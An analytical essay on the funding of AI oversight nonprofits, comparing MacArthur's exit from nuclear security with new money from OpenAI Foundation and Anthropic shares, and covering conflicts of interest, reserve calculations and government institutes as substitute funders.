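Some groups did receive multi-year awards before the funding ended. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership for Global Security* lists two grants to that think tank, $400,000 for one year in 2021 and then $800,000 in general support over two years, so the yearly amount stayed level until the end. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, describes one organization that used a multi-year award to obtain matching money from an individual donor, and another that proposed to put its final award into an endowment for a permanent fellowship.

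Advance notice gives a grantee time to replace a grant before the money stops. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost its largest grant, $335,000 a year out of a budget of about $1.2 million. If such a group took four years to replace the grant at a steady rate, and the money stopped at once, it would fall short by a total of $670,000. If the old funder kept paying in full for the first three of those years, the shortfall would be only about $42,000. Real groups will usually do worse, because the funder's other grantees will be asking the same donors for money at the same time.

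The center's notice was also less useful than the table suggests. In *‘A big blow’*, its executive director, Tierney (2021), told supporters that he had learned of the decision in late spring, not February. In July he still did not know whether the center would get any capstone money. MacArthur's staff later advised other funders to plan the end concretely from the start and to announce it clearly. However, in early 2024 MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, told Inside Philanthropy he was confident the foundation would still be active in peace and security in some form. Tierney was still hoping it would reconsider, and a grantee with that hope has less reason to make painful cuts.

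MacArthur nevertheless handled its exit far better than most funders in the earlier cases. FTX's grantees had no warning, and Good Ventures published no timetable in 2024. Rachel Bronson, who led the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thanked MacArthur for the three years, though she called its departure disruptive. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, an article on how foundations end grants, recommends MacArthur's practice as a model. It also shows how much luck can matter when a funder leaves. One nonprofit lost about 5% of its budget when the Open Society Foundations restructured, then got $8 million from the donor MacKenzie Scott the following year. Its leader had been the only nonprofit head quoted by name in a New York Times story about the cuts.

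### What happened to the grantees

ORS Impact interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024 and found that all ten core organizations had taken steps to raise money, and nearly half had secured some replacement funding. This is the best measured effect of the exit, but the MacArthur Foundation's published summary gives no amounts, so the new funding may have replaced only a small part of the lost grants. The finding also covers only the ten organizations MacArthur had chosen to protect, which leaves out most of its 88 earlier grantees.

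The summary mentions no closures, but the interviews ended just as the last projects did, so they would not have covered a group that ran out of money in 2025. At least one group that lost a large grant survived. Tierney called his center "very stable" in early 2024, and it was still publishing analysis in November 2026, though this does not show whether it has as many staff as before.

The evidence on mergers is weaker. Toma reported in June 2022 that two advocacy groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, would soon merge. In 2023, N Square, a network that promotes new approaches to nuclear risk, was considering whether to merge with others or spin off programs. Neither case shows that MacArthur's exit was the cause.

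Toma had predicted "with very high confidence" a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". ORS Impact reported that a few grantees had noticed people leaving, starting with women and people of color who had recently joined the field, because of limited funding and undesirable working conditions. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its final funding on bringing in new people, so its exit may have undone some of that work. But the summary has no count of departures and no estimate of how many people would have left anyway, so it is not enough to confirm a brain drain on the scale Toma predicted.

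Much of the other testimony is about the future. When ORS Impact asked the core grantees how they saw it, a couple felt that their organization or the field was in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident. The fears were reasonable, since MacArthur had been the largest foundation left in the field, but they are forecasts from people who had good reason to tell other donors that the need was urgent.

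Toma also sees a possible benefit in a funder's exit, because it can prompt groups on what she calls "philanthropic life-support" to close or merge. Such a group has only one donor, which favors it but does not give it enough to do its work well. She may well be right about some groups, but she does not name them. An exit also does not select for quality, because the groups most likely to close are those with few other donors, which could easily include an excellent group with an unpopular subject.

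### How long new donors took

Toma expected the field to be short by about $5 million a year after 2023. She took MacArthur's giving as $15 million a year and subtracted the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy planned to give. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* gives an earlier estimate of more than $7 million. If MacArthur had been giving $20 million, Toma's method would produce a gap of $10 million.

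All these estimates assume that Longview carried out its plan and that one donor's money can substitute for another's. If Longview spent $10 million on new projects while several of MacArthur's grantees closed, the field's total funding would still look almost healthy.

Longview had announced its program by June 2022, within 16 months of MacArthur's email. It might have entered the field anyway, since the program's co-leader, Carl Robichaud, had run nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made larger grants in late 2023 and early 2024, including $3 million to start an organization and $2.5 million for a new project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

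In 2025 Founders Pledge, Longview, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the foundation PAX sapiens formed a joint fund, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) explains that most promising projects cost more than any one funder could pay. Carnegie reports that the consortium's call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications and that the consortium chose 12 of them, awarding $5.44 million in total.

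That is a little over a third of what MacArthur used to give in a year, and it was not all new money, because at least three of the four founding members were already funding the field. The call was also for novel work, while MacArthur's core grantees mainly needed to pay for salaries and offices. Grants for those costs could be very small. The small Prospect Hill Foundation's *2023 Grants* list includes $50,000 to the Arms Control Association for "Securing Institutional Future". Tierney's center would have needed almost seven such grants every year to replace its MacArthur grant.

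A new donor who arrives after an exit can also gain a great deal of control. Founders Pledge regards this as an opportunity, because groups that need money may be willing to change how they work. For example, it suggests that after a funding crisis in biosecurity, donors could require every grantee to adopt rules about publishing dangerous findings. The rules might be good, but the grantees would now depend on a new funder instead of the old one.

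### Where AI oversight differs

MacArthur's exit did not stop governments from monitoring nuclear material. The main nonproliferation treaty has its own inspection system, and diplomats could keep negotiating without a foundation's help. AI has no comparable treaty, and nonprofits do some of the most important outside tests of AI models, so losing them could leave a larger gap. Even in the nuclear field, governments are poor substitutes for independent critics because they own the weapons that nuclear experts want to reduce. Toma compares private donors' giving with the roughly $63 billion a year that the US government spends on nuclear programs, but spending on weapons does not pay for outside scrutiny of them.

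The prospects for finding new donors are better in AI than in nuclear security. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, less than 1% of one year's peace and security funding went to nuclear issues. Even donors interested in nuclear technology often preferred to promote nuclear energy. Nuclear News' *The Nuclear Scaling Initiative* (2026) reports that Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia and another donor gave $5 million in October 2024 to start the initiative, which aims to build nuclear power plants much faster. The Bezos Earth Fund later committed $3.5 million, according to the same article. AI, by contrast, has growing public attention and several new funders, although some of their money comes from the companies that need oversight.

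AI evaluators also have much less time to wait for those donors. About four years passed between MacArthur's announcement and the nuclear consortium, which would be far too long for an AI evaluator. Nuclear experts have worked on some of the same materials and treaties for decades, so a specialist who loses a job for a year can return to many of the same problems. But if METR had closed for 2026, it would not have written its four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a new donor in 2027 could not have paid for a timely public warning about the models of 2026.

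## Money from AI company shares: the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors

AI safety groups expect a great deal of new money soon, whereas nuclear security groups waited years for new donors after MacArthur left. But most of the new money will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that evaluators test. Some of those shares already belong to a charity, some belong to a fund that Anthropic owns, and the rest belong to people who have promised to give them away.

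### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, started 2025 with about $14 million. When OpenAI restructured that October, the foundation got a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. By the end of the year its holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times.

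The OpenAI Foundation is the most secure of the new sources because it already owns its shares. But it can spend the money as slowly as it likes, because it is legally a public charity and so is exempt from the rule that makes most large foundations pay out 5% of their assets every year (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, 2026). Five percent of its $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The foundation has promised at least $1 billion for 2026, or about 0.6%, and $25 billion for health and AI resilience with no time frame (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026).

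All but one of the OpenAI Foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor, the foundation's chair, says this close connection is an advantage because the foundation will have more to give if OpenAI succeeds. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that the two were tied "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She prefers the approach from the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become companies only if their charitable assets went to separately governed foundations.

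The "AI resilience" program covers much more than oversight. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs it, and it will work on model safety, safer tools for young users, and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The nonprofit's earlier safety grants were small. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million in total, including $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

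The foundation's announced plans for 2026 mostly concern other subjects:

- $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)
- $250 million to help workers and economies adapt to AI, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*
- a joint $50 million program to improve city services, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Rockefeller Foundation, OpenAI Foundation Announce $50 Million Partnership*

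By early December the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 could therefore be right, but the recipients are unknown without a list of the resilience grants.

There is a little evidence that the OpenAI Foundation will fund the company's critics. It gave $450,000 in general support to PICO California, a community organizing network in a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. The grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to all US charities. But PICO does not test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI subpoenaed other members of the coalition.

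### Anthropic's fund, pledges and matching

Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the listing price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its employees have made charitable commitments.

Anthropic has set aside 5% of its stock, nearly 850 million shares, for the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Sultan and Shah reported in October, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, that stockholders still had to approve the commitment. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, summarizing a TechCrunch article, reports that the fund has since received the shares. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50%, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share.

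Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so the shares have not gone to an independent charity. The fund may not use the shares for lobbying or political donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. In October, Anthropic had not explained how it would govern the fund, who would be eligible or when the money would go out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The company has suggested large gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. If the fund gave a grant to an evaluator, Anthropic would in effect be paying for its own oversight. METR, for example, could not accept such a grant under its current rules.

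Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL. The prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable, which makes them less binding than Anthropic's other, smaller commitments.

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charities of their choice through a company matching program, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could come to about $53 billion.

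Employees could still fail to give what they pledged, but the match makes this less likely. If a longer-serving employee keeps $1 million instead of giving it, her chosen charity also loses $3 million from Anthropic. The match also increases employees' influence over which charities grow, because a charity receives four dollars in total for each dollar a longer-serving employee gives.

### When employees can sell or give

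Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The dates below combine reports from Mint (*Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*), Financial Express (*Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*) and Gulf News (*Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*).

| Date | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Employees may sell 10% of their shares |
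| 15 December 2026 | Holders of less than 0.5% of the company can start to sell more |
| After the first results as a public company | Employees may sell another 35% |
| By mid-May 2027 | Up to 3 billion more shares become available across all holders |
| November 2027 | The founders' 365-day restriction on most of their stock ends |

After the first two opportunities to sell shares, most employees will have to schedule sales under a written plan, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. This keeps them from trading on inside information, but it also keeps donors from selling shares quickly to help a nonprofit in trouble.

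### The $37 billion estimate

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published a widely read estimate that put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of this each year would mean $37 billion in annual donations, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Berger has predicted about $40 billion a year, but TNW considers this essentially a restatement of Ransohoff's model, so it does not independently confirm her figure.

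Ransohoff's estimate covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare. It multiplies two uncertain numbers, the value of the assets and the fraction given away each year. She notes that the total could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave a larger fraction. With $740 billion in assets, that would take a payout of 13.5%. A 5% payout on the original $370 billion would produce only $18.5 billion.

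The OpenAI Foundation is already giving far less than the 10% a year used in the model. If about $167 billion of the $370 billion belongs to the foundation, a 10% payout would be $16.7 billion a year, but it has promised at least $1 billion for 2026. Replacing the $16.7 billion with $1 billion lowers the estimate from $37 billion to about $21 billion, even if nobody's shares lose value.

Anthropic's share price then showed how uncertain the asset values are. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company closed its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion but had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. A fall to $1 trillion would be a 43% loss in nine days. The table below shows how such a fall would affect Anthropic's commitments, in billions of dollars. It includes the Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist when Ransohoff wrote.

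| Commitment | At the listing price | At the first day's close | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 112 | 131 | 75 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 71 | 83 | 47 |
| Company matching | 46 | 53 | 30 |
| Employees' pledges | 20 | 24 | 13 |
| **Total, rounded** | **250** | **290** | **165** |
| **10% of the total** | **25** | **29** | **17** |

Possible yearly giving falls by about $12 billion, more than six times what Manifund expects all funders to spend on AI safety in 2026. But when Ransohoff made her estimate, Anthropic's most recent valuation was well below the first day's close. If she used a figure near that May's valuation of $965 billion, the fall in Anthropic's value only returned it to about the level her model started from.

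### Oversight budgets that follow AI share prices

If oversight nonprofits come to rely on money from AI company shares, their budgets could rise and fall with the value of the companies they oversee. TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would reduce funding for AI audits just as the case for them grew stronger.

A fall in AI company shares could leave donors with less to give evaluators, and the harm would depend on why the shares fell. If AI progress has slowed, evaluators may have fewer dangerous new models to test, so a smaller budget would do less harm. But if investors have lost patience with the companies' spending, the companies might cut their own safety teams while continuing to release powerful models. A serious accident could also cause the fall, and evaluators would then have less money to investigate it.

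Having several funders would not help much if technology shares fell together, as they did in 2022. On the morning after Anthropic's listing, shares in Nvidia and other chip companies were also falling in premarket trading. A bad enough year for technology shares could reduce the budgets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's donors and Good Ventures at once.

Even at the lower price, Anthropic's donors could easily fund all existing oversight nonprofits. One percent of $17 billion is $170 million, more than twice what METR raised in its record six months. The greater danger is that a nonprofit will hire people when share prices are high and be unable to pay them later. An expected gift of shares worth $10 million at the first day's close would be worth about $5.7 million if the company's value fell to $1 trillion.

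Donors can reduce this risk by selling early, and Anthropic let employees sell some shares well before the listing. In May 2025 it offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026, employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in total, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports.

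Selling shares early makes a gift safer but can also make it much smaller. The 2025 buyback valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. At $1 trillion, the company is worth about 16 times as much, so a donor who sold in 2025 probably has much less to give than if she had waited. People who believe in the company will be reluctant to sell early.

The restrictions on sales also limit how much of their planned giving employees can protect from a fall in the share price. Suppose an employee with one million shares wanted to give them all away on the first day, when they closed at about $97 each. She could sell only 100,000, for $9.7 million. If the company's value then fell to $1 trillion, her other 900,000 shares would be worth about $50 million. She would have roughly $60 million to give instead of $97 million. That is about $4 million more than if she had sold nothing.

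Donor-advised funds are more useful once employees can transfer their shares, because the charity that runs the account can then sell them promptly. After the sale, the money for later grants no longer depends on Anthropic's share price. Daffy, one of the companies Anthropic works with on these accounts, expects AI employees to give more quickly than earlier generations of donors. But money can stay in such an account for years, which doesn't help an evaluator that needs to pay salaries now.

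A nonprofit can also protect itself by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them, basing its hiring only on money it already has, and asking donors to pledge a dollar amount instead of a number of shares.

### Employees who fund their employer's evaluators

The conflict of interest is harder to remove, because it would exist even if Anthropic's share price never changed. Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI abilities, recommends that independent bodies review major AI companies' safety claims. It requires these bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led this version, acknowledged on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become "a major source of donations" for possible reviewers.

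An evaluator that gets most of its funding from Anthropic's employees would have a good reason to care whether they liked its reports. Under a narrow reading, though, it has no financial interest in the company if it owns no Anthropic shares.

Donations from Anthropic's employees could affect the field without anyone at the company threatening an evaluator. Many employees probably believe Anthropic is developing AI responsibly, or they would work elsewhere. They may prefer an evaluator that helps companies improve their safety measures to a campaign to stop those companies. If thousands of them donate accordingly, and Anthropic matches the gifts, those evaluators will grow much faster than the campaigns. According to Transformer, little of the money is likely to go to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which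 warns that such development could kill everyone.

The usual reply is that this money will come from many people who make their own decisions. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and some are probably critical of the company. An evaluator that offended one employee could still get money from another.

Most of the money would come from the seven founders, however. At the listing price, their pledges are worth $112 billion, while employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts are worth about $66 billion. If the founders' pledges are equal and about 2,650 employees account for equal shares of the rest, the effective number of funders is about 18, still far better than the field's current 3.0. But these donors would share an employer and own the same stock, and many would have the same friends and advisers, so they might well respond to a damaging report in the same way.

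### Does an intermediary remove the conflict?

Many newly rich Anthropic employees will not have time to choose nonprofits themselves. They can give through intermediaries such as Longview and Coefficient Giving, which invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Staff at the intermediary can then choose the grants, so an evaluation nonprofit may never deal with the employees whose money funds it.

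Giving through an intermediary removes the most direct kind of pressure a donor can put on a grantee. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives $1 million a year to a pooled fund, whose staff use it to support an evaluator. If the evaluator then publishes a report that embarrasses Anthropic, the employee cannot take back her gift or order the staff to drop the evaluator.

An Anthropic employee who gives to a fund can refuse to give next year if an evaluator it supports criticizes the company, and the fund's staff know this. They can ignore her if she provides 1% of the fund's money, but they have reason to worry about offending Anthropic's employees if together they provide 60%. A critical report might also push down Anthropic's share price, which could make her next gift smaller even if she admired the evaluator's honesty.

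The way the money travels affects which of these problems remain.

| How the money travels | Who chooses the evaluator | What the donor can do after a damaging report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | The employee | Stop giving to that evaluator | The donor's name, if the evaluator publishes it |
| Donor-advised fund | Usually the employee, by recommendation | Recommend another group | Often only the name of the charity that runs the account |
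| Pooled fund | The intermediary's staff | Stop giving to the fund | Usually the fund's name, but not whose money it was |
| Pooled fund that limits and publishes industry money | The intermediary's staff | Stop giving, with limited effect | How much comes from AI company employees |

An ordinary pooled fund thus weakens the conflict but also makes it harder to see. Readers can ask whether a direct donor works for the company under review, but if the gift is pooled, they may find only Longview's name on the evaluator's website. To remove most of the conflict, an intermediary could limit the share of its oversight money that comes from any one company's employees, publish that share, and make grants for several years at a time so that donors who lose interest can't quickly affect an evaluator's funding.

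METR's rule against gifts made by AI company employees or at their direction is hard to apply in practice because METR also accepts money through a pooled fund at Longview. If an Anthropic employee gave to the fund without choosing a recipient, and Longview's staff chose METR, the gift might satisfy the wording of the rule even though the money came from Anthropic shares. METR could avoid this by asking Longview to fund its grants to METR from other donors' money, but this would make little difference if Longview then spent the Anthropic money on something it would have funded anyway.

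The Astralis Foundation has a simpler policy of refusing such money altogether. Transformer expected Astralis to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, but this policy would require it to turn down their donations.

Berger has said that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." That description would become less accurate if Coefficient Giving attracted Anthropic's employees as donors. In July, Berger said he did not expect his organization to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in distributing the new money.

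Intermediaries also talk to one another, so if one rejects an evaluator, the next may not assess it fully independently. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation compare notes. The foundation also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its health program.

An intermediary can work well when it is independent of the donor and has plenty of other money. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The institute chooses the projects through its existing process, and OpenAI provided about 22% of the fund's $34 million, so the fund could continue without OpenAI's support. However, the fund pays for alignment research, not for reports on whether OpenAI's products are safe, so OpenAI has less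 reason to mind what the researchers find.

### How safety groups have responded

People in the field began preparing almost a year before the listing. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio Detection, argued that donations would do more good before Anthropic's money arrived than after. He also thought the money would be safer for nonprofits than FTX's, because a fall in Anthropic's shares would not give anyone grounds to reclaim past gifts. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving urged organizations to expect more media attention and to invest in "high-integrity conduct".

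Others distrust the money or the people who will distribute it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The accusation is hard to assess, because a funder could also turn down PauseAI US if it disagreed with the campaign or doubted it would work.

Before the listing, some prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters against using AI to build ever more powerful AI. One was Jacob Coxon, who had quit his research job at Anthropic in September.

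These critics do not feel they must keep quiet to remain eligible for Anthropic's money. But they may be the least likely to receive it, and Nolan does not report that any of them turned down a donation. A better test will come after employees can sell most of their shares. If groups that want binding limits on Anthropic then grow much more slowly than groups that work with the company, and the gap is widest where employees provide the money, donors' preferences will be a likely explanation.

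### What had arrived by December 2026

No public total shows how much of this money had reached oversight nonprofits by early December 2026. The amount from Anthropic's listing was probably small, because most employees could sell only a tenth of their shares. Some employees may have donated money from the earlier sales, but private donors do not have to announce their gifts.

Anthropic's own large commitments have mostly gone to work other than AI safety and evaluation, including $200 million with the Gates Foundation, $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, and $50 million for the city of San Francisco. KSL reports that nonprofits are not counting on an immediate windfall. This is sensible, since an evaluator planning its 2027 budget cannot yet know how much its possible donors' shares will be worth or whether those donors will want to fund it.

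## If the largest funder left: what would remain and who could pay

Nonprofits cannot yet budget for gifts of Anthropic shares, so if Coefficient Giving left, they would have to rely on what other funders already give. Manifund's digest puts expected AI safety giving for 2026 at $1,852 million, of which $852 million would remain without Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. A group that evaluates OpenAI and refuses the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million could seek funding from the remaining $602 million, which comes from eleven funders. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped funding AI safety altogether, SFF and Lightcone Commons would also lose roughly $35 million of that.

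The $602 million is slightly more than the whole field received in 2025, but the eleven funders already have their own grantees. They could support Coefficient Giving's former grantees only by giving more or dropping someone else. They would also be short of people to read the applications, since only about 65 of the field's roughly 140 grantmaking staff work outside Coefficient Giving.

The field would look more diversified without Coefficient Giving. The effective number of funders would rise from 3.0 to 5.5 because the remaining funders are closer to each other in size. This number measures how evenly funders share the cost, so it can rise even when the field loses more than half of its money.

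The loss would probably be gradual. Part of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is committed for 2027 and 2028, so if it stopped making new grants but kept its promises, Redwood and Epoch would have time to look for other donors.

No public figure shows how much of the $602 million goes to oversight rather than to courses, alignment research and other safety work. In 2024, about 15% of Open Philanthropy's money for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding went to benchmarks for AI agents. If the other funders spent the same share on oversight, the total would be about $90 million. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because oversight includes more than benchmarks and these funders have different priorities. Coefficient Giving has recommended about $58 million a year for Redwood and Epoch together, and replacing it would take nearly two-thirds of the $90 million. METR and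 other evaluators already depend on some of the same donors.

### How long one organization would last

If a nonprofit spends exactly what it takes in, then loses a share c of its income without cutting spending or replacing the money, it falls short by c times its annual budget each year. Reserves that would cover r years of spending therefore last r/c years. With one year's reserves, a group that loses 96% of its income lasts 12.5 months, while one that loses 30% lasts 40 months.

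Coefficient Giving provides close to 96% of Epoch's donations, but its share of donations and contracts combined was about 83% in 2025. At that share, if Coefficient Giving left and the contracts continued, reserves equal to a year's spending would last 14 or 15 months.

Spending cuts help the less dependent group far more. If a group cuts its spending by a share k of the original budget, its reserves last r/(c − k) years. A 25% cut extends the runway of the first group, which depends on one donor for almost everything, from 12.5 months to only 17. The same cut extends the second group's from 40 months to 20 years, because the cut nearly balances its budget.

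Notice and new donors can be added to the calculation. Suppose other donors replace the lost income at a steady rate over T years, starting when the funder announces its exit, and the funder keeps paying in full for n of those years. When the payments stop, donors have replaced a fraction n/T of the income. The yearly shortfall is then c(1 − n/T) of the budget, and it shrinks to zero over the remaining T − n years. The total shortfall, in years of spending, is

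c(T − n)² / 2T,

and the group survives without cuts if its reserves are at least that large. The table gives the reserves it would need, in months of normal spending.

| Income lost | Time to replace it | No notice | One year's notice | Two years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2 years | 11.5 months | 2.9 months | 0 |
| 96% | 4 years | 23 months | 13 months | 5.8 months |
| 30% | 2 years | 3.6 months | 0.9 months | 0 |
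| 30% | 4 years | 7.2 months | 4.1 months | 1.8 months |

(These figures assume that the group spends any new donations that arrive during the notice period. If it saved them, it would need less.)

Nuclear security groups waited about four years between MacArthur's announcement and the new joint fund. An evaluator that lost 96% of its income without notice and gradually replaced it over four years would need almost two years' reserves. With two years' notice, it would need less than six months' reserves. A funder that wants to leave responsibly can therefore help its grantees a great deal by telling them early enough, without giving them more money than it had planned.

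The calculation also assumes that the new donors eventually replace all the lost funding. If they replaced only half, the group that lost 96% of its budget would still be short by 48% every year and would have to shrink by about half.

### What money cannot quickly restore

If an evaluator closed and a new donor offered to reopen it a year later, its researchers would probably have taken other jobs. Resolution, an alignment research group that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, says in its launch post that the shortage of experienced researchers is one of the bottlenecks to spending money in the field, and that its own recruitment may make the shortage worse.

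The new donor's money could not restore the old evaluator's access to companies either. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR has the highest tier. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

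Anthropic also told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. So if METR closed and a donor hired equally good people to replace it, they would probably start with less access and less freedom to publish than METR has now. They would also need good computer security. Resolution expects that some AI companies will share their most advanced models only with outside groups that have invested heavily in it.

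Tests related to weapons or hacking may involve classified information, for which staff need security clearances. Governments grant clearances, usually after months of checks and only for jobs that require them. Philanthropists can pay experts who already have clearances, but they cannot grant clearances to new staff.

### Does spreading income protect a nonprofit?

The main theory behind this question comes from Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. They argue that an organization depends on whoever controls a resource it needs, and depends on them more if the resource is important, if the supplier can decide freely who gets it, and if there are few other suppliers. Money from Coefficient Giving fits this description for Epoch. Access to unreleased models fits it even better for METR, since only Anthropic can give access to Anthropic's internal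 systems.

The theory predicts that more donors will make a nonprofit freer, but the evidence that they also make it financially safer is weak. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Chia-Ko Hung and Mark Hager found at most a small average benefit from diversifying revenue. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, they explain that diversification helped in some studies, made no difference in others and did harm in the rest. The studies measured different outcomes, from revenue growth to survival, so part of the disagreement may come from their methods.

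Research has not settled whether diversifying revenue helps a nonprofit's finances. *Revenue composition and financial health* covers 11,335 emergency health and humanitarian nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and finds that diversification harmed their finances. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* concludes that nonprofits should not take for granted the textbook trade-off, in which varied income brings less money on average but a steadier supply.

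Hager and Hung give several reasons why the benefit might be small. Each new source of income takes staff time and often new skills, because someone who writes good grant applications may not know how to sell a service. This could be a lot of work for an AI evaluator, since replacing Epoch's $22.7 million gift would take 57 grants of the average size that SFF made in 2025, or about 870 of the average size that Manifund made. New income can also discourage existing donors, who may assume that a group with a large government contract no longer needs them. And the new source may be less reliable than the old one.

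Adding donors also protects a nonprofit less when their budgets rise and fall together, which matters a lot in AI safety because many donors own technology shares. If four equal donors' budgets vary independently, a nonprofit they all support has half as much variation in its income as a nonprofit with one such donor. If the correlation between any two of the budgets is 0.5, the variation is 79% as large as with a single donor, and at 0.8 it is 92%. A fourth or fifth donor may therefore protect a nonprofit from a change of mind but not from a market crash.

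This research does not establish that Epoch's dependence is harmless. Much of it compares *types* of income, such as donations, government contracts and sales. In Hager and Hung's example, a thrift shop that lives entirely on gifts from thousands of people counts as concentrated, even though no single donor could close it by leaving. Most nonprofits in these studies also did not lose 96% of their income in any given year. Diversification could make little difference to a nonprofit's finances in an average year and still determine whether it survives losing its main donor.

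### Government institutes

Of the possible substitutes, the UK's AI Security Institute has the largest known government budget. It was due to get £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million (about $80 million) in each of the next four, according to DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology department. Taking over Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood and Epoch would use almost three-quarters of the $80 million. DSIT describes the money as enough to maintain current operations and warns that its figures are only a guide, so the institute has no obvious surplus for funding American nonprofits. If inflation is 2% a year, the last £60 million would buy about 6% less than the first.

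The institute already supports outside groups, including METR. But its Alignment Project, which funds some 60 research projects, takes money from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so even a government fund may not be free of company money.

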